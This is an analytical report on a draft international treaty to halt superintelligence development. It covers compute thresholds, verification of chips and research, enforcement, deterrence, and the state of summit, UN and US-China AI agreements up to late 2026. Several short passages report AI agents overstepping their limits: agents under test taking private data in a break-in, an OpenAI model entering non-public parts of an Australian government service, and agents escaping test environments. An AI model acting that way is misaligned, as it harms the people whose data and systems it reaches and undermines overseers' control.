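The chip threshold makes it impractical to train a large new model without registering, because the project would have to stay secret for about two years while its hardware went out of date. The threshold is less effective at preventing further training of existing models. Developers have published the weights of many strong models, and the owner of an unregistered cluster could train a small enough one past the legal limit in about ten weeks.

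### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, cites estimates from three to 60 in *The Closing Window* (2026).

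The table shows how long it would take before someone could match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, if research continued.

| Computing power available | If *g* is 3 | If *g* is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit** | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| **16 H100s running for a year** | 4.8 years | 1.3 years |
| **One H100 running for a year** | 7.3 years | 2 years |

The Technical Body could keep lowering the training limit, but it would have to lower the chip threshold as well. At the slower rate, the threshold would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after the next, and inspectors would eventually have to look for home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at the slower rate.

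This is a strong argument for the research ban, since no limit on computing power would last long without one. It also means the treaty depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part to check.

The draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations was based on the methods of 2025 and is already becoming outdated. After one more year of progress at the rates Barnett cites, a training run of that size would produce a model that previously took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Negotiators starting now would have a good reason to choose a lower limit, which would be harder to enforce.

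The assumption that existing models are safe to run is also weaker now. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If models can do prohibited research, inspectors have to watch what people use them for as well as how people train them. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest models with public weights are about a terabyte and would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so an unregistered cluster could run one.

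### What inspectors could check now

Some parts of the treaty would be much easier to verify than others.

| What inspectors would check | Main methods | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Newly made chips** | Tracking from the factory | Feasible, because few companies can make them |
| **Large data centres** | Satellites, power records | Mostly feasible, unless the owner hides them |
| **Small clusters** | Sales records, whistleblowers | Unreliable |
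| **What registered chips are doing** | Inspectors, sensors, records of workloads | Partly ready |
| **Secret research** | Interviews, intelligence | Uncertain |
| **Whether every copy of a model is gone** | None | Unsolved |

Chip production is the easiest to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at these few factories. But China is building its own supply chain, so production may become harder to watch and halt.

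Finding existing chips is harder. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips.

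The treaty therefore bans clusters far too small for satellites to find reliably. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the training limit in about 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with two other proposals that set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher than the draft's. Even a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach that limit. A looser treaty would be much easier to verify, but it would allow far more capable models.

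Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of these in one place could reach the treaty's training limit in under three hours, although a site that large would be difficult to hide.

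### Checking what a chip is doing

At a registered site, inspectors would have to tell banned training from permitted use. The operator could keep a record of every workload. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results matched. They would also compare the site's power use with the record to check for undeclared work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent ways to catch a violation. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to read the data passing between chips and the other to measure their power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These could start soon, but the technical methods need much more development before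 they could resist a determined state.

If each method has an even chance of catching a given violation, adding the three technical methods to the three human ones cuts the chance that it goes undetected from 12.5% to about 1.6%. These figures assume that the methods fail independently, but a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach the people inspectors interview.

Other technical papers also find that the tools are immature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) concluded that the vast majority of the methods it examined would need years of research before they could be used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power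 use, but only when the operator is not trying to disguise it. A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off, and inspectors can easily check that they stay off. This makes the immature technology for checking chip use less of an obstacle to a halt, at least for registered chips. It would mainly make a halt more expensive, because businesses would lose the use of existing AI until better checks were ready.

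Another method is to connect chips with slow cables. Training usually needs chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slow cables prevent training but still let the chips run finished models. This may not work for long. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. The draft therefore bans research on this kind of training.

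To check the research ban, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods, some meant for secret projects and others for organisations that governments already know to be risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so a government could hardly recruit many of them for a secret project unnoticed. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape attention. Tracking people would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

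A government that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and would face at most 20 such visits a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that could power 100 H100s or more. If a tenth of them were in one country, 20 visits would cover at most 2% of that country's share. That is too few for random searches, so inspectors would need good tips about where to look.

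Another serious flaw is that the United States and China, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, could each veto an inspection of their own territory, because the Executive Council must approve every inspection by consensus. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries continue their own spying and forbidding them to hide sites from each other's satellites. A veto would also look suspicious, which might discourage either country from using it.

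### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Scher and colleagues took most of their ideas from arms control. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a numerical cap much like the draft treaty's cap on AI training. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced their long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries told each other where those weapons were, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear sites. Although Taiwan is not a party to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, it accepts the agency's inspections, and it could do the same for its chip factories.

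These precedents are good evidence that rivals who deeply distrust each other will sometimes admit inspectors, but weaker evidence that inspections would work as well for AI, partly because a model is so easy to copy. Making a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few countries can produce. A model is a file that can fit on a portable drive, and developers save many copies while they train it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A country that had trained a dangerous model could destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it had done so. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) concedes that software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes", which is why the treaty concentrates on chips.

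AI chips are also harder to classify than nuclear material. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and a power station normally needs far less enrichment than a bomb. The same AI chip can run a customer-service chatbot or train a banned model. Training a model to a given level of capability also becomes three times easier every year, while enriching uranium does not.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it. All four built nuclear weapons, yet people generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single failure to stop superintelligence could kill everyone, so an AI treaty would have to succeed more completely than the nuclear one, and with weaker tools.

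Unlike the Cold War's leaders, who had seen what a nuclear bomb does to a city, today's leaders have never seen a superintelligence, and Trump has called warnings about it a hoax. START I also took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If an AI treaty took as long, the methods it depends on might have stopped working by the time it was signed.

### Cheating and the use of force

The obvious objection is that states would cheat. Scher and colleagues reply that a large secret project needs many people and chips, that the treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum, and that a state which built superintelligence would endanger itself. The last point would deter only leaders who believe superintelligence is dangerous. A leader who thought it would be safe and bring enormous power would have a strong reason to cheat.

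A treaty could still help even if some cheating went undetected. A secret site with 1,000 chips would progress much more slowly than companies that openly train with 100,000, so the world would gain time. How much that time helps depends on how likely the secret project is to succeed. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to decide whether a rival's secret project had become more dangerous than ending the treaty.

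If one government accused another of a violation, the accused would have five days to explain. The Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. That member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

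These measures would also apply to countries that never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It could still face an attack later if it tried to build superintelligence.

Critics can reasonably object that attacking a data centre could start a war. The draft cites the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous. A country outside the treaty would also have made no promise not to retaliate, and it might not believe that the attack was limited to AI.

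Scher and colleagues answer that states frightened of superintelligence might attack each other even without a treaty. With clear rules, a country would at least know what it must not do and have a chance to prove its innocence. This is a good reason to prefer agreed rules to none, but it doesn't solve the problem of a violation by one of the two leading powers, since each could veto any penalty the Council proposed. The other power would then have to choose between tolerating the violation and risking nuclear war.

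### Concentration of power and lost benefits

The treaty would give the United States and China a great deal of power over everyone else. Only members could own large AI clusters, and amendments would take effect once the Council agreed to them. Members outside the Council could make recommendations but would have no vote unless the Council admitted them. Governments would also gain new powers to monitor computing and question scientists, which an authoritarian state could use against its critics.

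Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might be unbeatable. They suggest narrow powers and more transparency as safeguards. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any use of a tool that can shut down chips remotely, as a further safeguard. Scher and colleagues' reply is persuasive as a comparison with an unregulated race but less so as a defence of this particular draft, since a larger council could prevent superintelligence just as well, though it might decide more slowly.

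People would also lose whatever better AI could have given them. The draft limits this loss by leaving existing models and narrow research alone, but the proposal is for governments to be ready to halt for decades. If each year of delay means six million preventable deaths, as in the earlier estimate, a 20-year halt would mean about 120 million, or 1.5% of the world's population. Counting only those lives, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points.

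For someone who puts that chance at 10%, this test is easy to pass. But if AI would end death, the threshold would rise to 15 points. A 20-year halt would then fail the test for that person even if it removed the whole risk, unless future generations also count. Supporters of the treaty therefore have to justify how long the halt would last, as well as why it is needed.

Scher and colleagues argue for a long halt because alignment may be very hard and governments would need years to prepare for problems such as mass unemployment and the misuse of AI. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because a system weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, and a stronger one may not be trustworthy. They suggest that the halt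 could end once alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years, but the treaty's draft articles do not include this condition.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without signing a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country rushing to build superintelligence would frighten its rivals, who could sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack. If every country expects this, none has much to gain by trying. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

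The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states already have the means and the motive to threaten sabotage. They want to make the resulting standoff stable, and say they are not calling for attacks.

Deterrence has some advantages over a treaty. It could begin at once, without requiring China and the United States to trust each other, agree on a training limit or admit foreign inspectors. It might also slow both sides equally. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would only delay advanced AI. They also warn that it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles.

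Nuclear deterrence also has a much clearer trigger. A government can tell when a nuclear weapon has exploded, but a training run for superintelligence may look like any other. Suppose one in 100 large AI projects is a real attempt to build superintelligence, and spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. For every 100 projects, they would raise about 11 alarms on average, and about ten of those would be false. Under a treaty, a government could ask for an explanation or an inspection before it acted, while deterrence alone might force it to choose between sabotaging a harmless project and ignoring a dangerous one.

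The two approaches overlap, because the MIRI draft also relies on the threat of force. Both would be safer if the United States and China knew more about each other's work. Scher and colleagues describe steps the two countries could take long before a full treaty. They could promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, set up secure lines between senior officials, and exchange the locations of their data centres. Later, they could give each other notice before large training runs. Each step would make an alarming mistake less likely, even if neither government accepted a ban.

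## What governments have agreed: summits, the UN and US-China talks

By early December 2026, governments had signed nothing that limits how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it. They had agreed on summit declarations, a human rights convention, a UN panel of scientists and a channel through which the United States and China can tell each other about AI incidents. MIRI, whose draft treaty has numerical caps, inspectors and penalties, would welcome that channel as an early step, but most of the draft's provisions have no counterpart in any text that governments have signed.

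### Four summits, from Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised little beyond studying the risks together and meeting again. The declaration is still the clearest statement about frontier AI that both the United States and China have signed.

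The strongest promise came from companies at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks and define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level.

On paper, the Seoul commitment was a conditional pause covering much of the industry, but each company set its own thresholds and the text had no penalties. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording, but the text gave governments no power to object. Companies mostly kept their promise to publish a framework, which was the easier part of the commitment.

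| Summit | Who signed | What they promised | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | 28 countries and the EU | To study frontier risks together | No leading AI country |
| **Seoul, May 2024** | 16 companies, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU | Companies: safety frameworks and a stop above their own risk thresholds. Ministers: work on shared thresholds | China did not sign the ministers' text |
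| **Paris, February 2025** | About 60 countries and international bodies | Inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain |
| **Delhi, February 2026** | More than 80 countries | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | No leading AI country |

When France hosted the event in 2025, it renamed it the AI Action Summit and announced enormous investments. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final statement, for different reasons. Vance objected to regulation that could stifle a promising technology, while the British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

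In Delhi, the United States and China both signed again. By then the text required so little that other countries could learn almost nothing about either government's plans from its signature. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Companies promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, which is useful but has little to do with the risk of losing control of a model.

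### Why the emphasis moved to growth

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found the same change outside the summits. The G7 group of rich democracies wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 that covered cybersecurity, biological threats and "self-replicating" models. Its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". NATO wanted its members to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted more risk in exchange for this speed.

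Counting words can mislead, however. After the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kraus lists this as part of the retreat, but the institute went on testing frontier models. It said it would stop looking at bias and freedom of speech, which were never the main concern of people who fear superintelligence. The American institute changed more, since its new duties included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

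Trump's return to office explains much of the shift, but Kraus shows that it began earlier. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although France had proposed covering those models about 18 months before. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former French minister Cédric O, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. Governments with a national AI company to protect will probably still hesitate to restrict it after Trump leaves office, so a new American president may not be enough to make a treaty possible.

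### The Council of Europe convention

The only binding international treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. The United States, Canada and Japan have signed, but China has not.

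The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council. President Biden's government signed for the United States, but ratification would normally need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and the Trump administration has no obvious reason to seek it.

States that ratify must make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. They must identify and reduce risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and report to the other members on what they have done. Each state must also consider a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it thinks incompatible with human rights, but it doesn't have to impose one. This clause covers uses, such as a form of surveillance, rather than the training of more capable models.

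The exclusions matter more for frontier AI:

- **National security and defence.** States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence at all.
- **Research and development.** It does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Private companies.** A state must apply the rules to its own agencies, but it can choose to deal with risks from companies by other measures.

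The exemption for companies reflects pressure during the negotiations from the United States, which, according to Kraus, wanted them left out. Together, the exclusions remove most of what a treaty on superintelligence would regulate, because private companies are developing the most capable models and use them internally before release. The exception for harmful testing might cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents under test took private data, but a government would first have to decide that this was a human rights matter.

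The convention addresses a real problem. It is meant to protect people from unfair or abusive uses of AI, and a welfare office can wrongly cut off someone's benefits using AI far less capable than a superintelligence. But a politician who cites the convention as proof that the world already has an AI treaty is not answering concerns about superintelligence.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN is the obvious place for an agreement that includes every country. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first major resolution on AI. The Biden administration introduced it, and all 193 members, including China, supported it. The nonbinding resolution called on countries to make AI safe and share its benefits.

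In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report. The dialogue brings governments and others together once a year, and its first meeting is scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. Both deal only with non-military AI, and the panel's reports are meant to inform policy without making policy recommendations.

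The model is partly the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has given governments a shared account of climate science since 1990. Its early reports helped bring about a framework treaty in 1992, but countries were still negotiating about emissions more than 30 years later. An annual report is also slow for a field where safety tests can become outdated within months.

The most telling result so far is the General Assembly's February 2026 vote to appoint the panel's members, which 117 countries supported and only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel can work without American support, but American companies train most of the models it most needs to understand, and it cannot make those companies share anything.

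The panel could still help a future treaty by assessing how likely a loss of control is, which supporters and opponents of a slowdown disagree about. A finding signed by both Chinese and American scientists would be harder for either government to dismiss as the other's propaganda. Such a finding would help less if governments already accepted the risk but expected the other side to cheat.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

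An agreement without the United States and China would leave out the countries whose companies are most likely to build superintelligence. Relations between the two countries are therefore a better indication of what international agreement is possible than a declaration with 80 signatures.

The two countries had already discussed AI under Biden. Officials met in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until trade officials revived them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry announced a "first dialogue" on 24 September, held during the eighth round of trade talks. Economic officials meeting in New York had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily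 News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list has three sentences on AI, which come between the items on drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas.

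The American and Chinese texts match closely. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ mainly in what they call the subject. The American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's term for AI, while the Chinese version keeps the usual name. Any later agreement about superintelligence in the usual sense will need to define the word carefully.

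What the two governments promised to do through the channel is much less clear:

| | What the September texts say |
|---|---|
| **What a government would report** | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", with no definition |
| **Who would receive the report** | Not specified |
| **How quickly** | Not specified |
| **Whether it must report** | They agreed to set up a channel, not to use it |
| **What happens next** | Not specified |

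The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later added that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents counted or what either side should do after an alert.

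### What the channel would need

Cold War precedents suggest that it is normal for agreements to start out vague. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, without promising to report anything in particular. They didn't agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. The better model for AI may be the convention that countries negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. It requires a state to report a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border, and to give its time, place and nature. Governments adopted the convention five months after the explosion, which shows that they can act quickly after a disaster frightens them.

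In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This could have happened in the Hugging Face case if the agents had picked a Chinese company instead. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents, and Chinese investigators could have spent that time examining what looked like a coordinated attack. A hotline to Washington could not have given them the explanation if no one there knew it.

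The hotline therefore depends on domestic reporting rules. No federal law yet requires an American company to tell the government about such an incident. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would do more for the hotline than most diplomacy could, because American officials would learn of incidents they could then report.

A channel between two countries also excludes every other country. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia would have had no part in a US-China arrangement, even though the incident affected its systems.

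Either side may also refuse to answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China suspended arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A channel that works only while relations are good is least useful when it is most needed. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which would help if they conclude it.

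### Shenzhen and the limits of agreement

By October, the US and China were discussing whether to make AI cooperation one of the results of their leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) nevertheless describes an agreement to establish basic safeguards. Trump said he and Xi had also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it, and they may have been talking about chatbots,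 given how his administration now uses the word.

The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to all military uses. However, Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The word "involved" covers both a person who has two seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer and a general who approved the whole operation a week earlier.

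The official Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's view that AI should always remain under human control, but it presents this as something Xi called for and does not mention guardrails or a military agreement. The understanding may well be real, but so far the evidence for it comes from American descriptions of a private conversation. The evidence for the September channel is stronger because both governments put it in writing.

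Bessent expected the continuing US-China dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's summary did not list these topics. But in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri similarly thinks the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. Testing before release is also the middle step in Amodei's list of possible agreements. However, American negotiators would be in the odd position of asking China about checks that American companies can still decline at home.

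Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start smaller, by sharing technical information that gives away no secrets. A method for detecting when an AI agent has left its test environment might qualify. If China used it, Americans would be safer too, and Chinese labs would gain little commercial advantage. Chan warns that distrust could slow even this kind of sharing.

### What China says it wants

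China set out its position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which calls for AI that stays under human control, an equal voice for developing countries, and an international institution within the UN framework. The initiative also opposes disrupting the supply of AI technology through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", plainly a reference to American export controls. Chinese leaders have repeated these points since, so Xi's remark in Shenzhen about human control wasn't a new concession to Trump.

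In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Li presented it as a way to share AI more widely, especially with poorer countries, and to bring national rules closer together. The proposed body is much closer to a development agency than to the inspectorate that treaty advocates want. It could still matter to them, because countries that got chips and models through it would have a reason to accept any safety standards it set. Critics can fairly suspect that it would also spread Chinese technology, as the American export programme spreads American technology.

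China regulates AI more tightly at home than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot able to influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers ask a model at least 1,000 test questions and check that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. Many of the unacceptable answers are political, so the rules are partly a form of censorship, but they also mean that Chinese officials already know how to stop a company from releasing a model.

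The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so a Chinese lab could still use an unreleased model to build a better one. A government safety framework published in 2024 and revised in 2025 discusses the danger of losing control of AI, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

The Chinese commerce ministry's condemnation of Amodei's September essay does not show that China would reject every slowdown. Amodei had asked China to accept both a speed limit and a permanent shortage of advanced chips, and it is hard to tell from Beijing's reply which it was refusing. The country that is behind usually gains when the leader slows down, and Xi asked for safety coordination both before and after the essay.

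### Whether chip controls help or hinder a deal

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. Amodei wants the US government to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he applauded the hotline in the same essay. His critics think these aims conflict.

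Supporters make two arguments. The first is that a chip shortage keeps China behind, which gives American developers time to spend on safety. This works only if they use the time that way, and nothing obliges them to. A company that is six months ahead of China but only two weeks ahead of its American rival will still feel pressure to hurry. The argument would be much stronger if a law like the SAFE AI Act were also in place.

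The other argument is that the controls give the United States leverage, because China may accept limits in exchange for chips. Whether this works depends on what happens to the controls after a deal. Suppose China values racing at 2 without controls and at 1 with them, because they leave it with fewer chips. It values a mutual slowdown at 3 if it can buy chips, but at only 1.25 if the controls stay and keep it behind the United States. If China slows and the United States cheats, China gets 0. The last column shows how confident China must be that the United States will keep its word for slowing to be worthwhile.

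| | China's value for racing | China's value for a deal that holds | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No controls** | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| **Controls that end with a deal** | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| **Controls that stay after a deal** | 1 | 1.25 | 80% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who all support export controls can disagree about diplomacy. Peter Salib wants to use the threat of restrictions to get a mutual deal, which fits the middle row. Amodei's position is closer to the bottom row. Controls that the United States will never lift in exchange for a deal are of little use in negotiations, though they may be justified for other reasons, such as keeping AI from China's army.

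Opponents reply that the controls also reduce trust. If the controls lowered China's confidence in American promises from 60% to 40%, the middle row would still show a deal where there was none before. A fall to 30% would prevent one. Nobody can measure that confidence, and the two sides' dispute is mostly about how far it has already fallen.

The Cold War offers some support for the controls. Western countries restricted exports of computers and other strategic technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after its collapse, and the superpowers signed their main arms treaties during those years. But those treaties limited missiles, and the embargo didn't keep the Soviet Union from having as many missiles as the United States. An AI treaty would limit chips, which the controls restrict, so China would be negotiating from a weaker position.

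Events in November fit both views. The United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, and the leaders still met warmly and talked about AI safety. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. So the controls did not prevent talks or a vague promise. But neither government has yet asked the other for a major concession, which is when lost trust would matter most.

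A less familiar objection to export controls is that they make a future treaty harder to verify. The verification methods that work best today rely on counting chips as they leave a few known factories. Export controls encourage China to build its own factories and encourage smugglers to hide the chips they bring in, and both make chips harder to count. On the other hand, if China has fewer chips, inspectors have fewer to find. A deal could also partly address smuggling by offering an amnesty to owners who declare illegal chips. Once China has its own advanced chip industry, the United States will have lost its leverage and its easiest way to check compliance, which is an argument for negotiating before that happens.

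### The agreements compared

In the table, "frontier AI" means that the text deals specifically with the most capable models. The last row shows the MIRI draft for comparison.

| Instrument | Binding? | Covers frontier AI? | Limits pace? | Can others verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration** | No | Yes | No | Little to verify |
| **Seoul company commitments** | No | Yes | Only above thresholds that companies set themselves | Partly, through published frameworks |
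| **Paris and Delhi statements** | No | Barely | No | Little to verify |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Yes, for states that ratify it | Not specifically | No | Partly, through states' own reports |
| **UN panel and dialogue** | No | Yes, except military AI | No | Nothing to verify |
| **US-China dialogue and incident channel** | No stated duty to report | Probably, but "incident" is undefined | No | No published method |
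| **US-China understanding on military AI** | No published text | Military uses only | No | No published method |
| **MIRI draft treaty** | Yes, if states joined | Yes | Yes, it halts development | Chips fairly well, research poorly |
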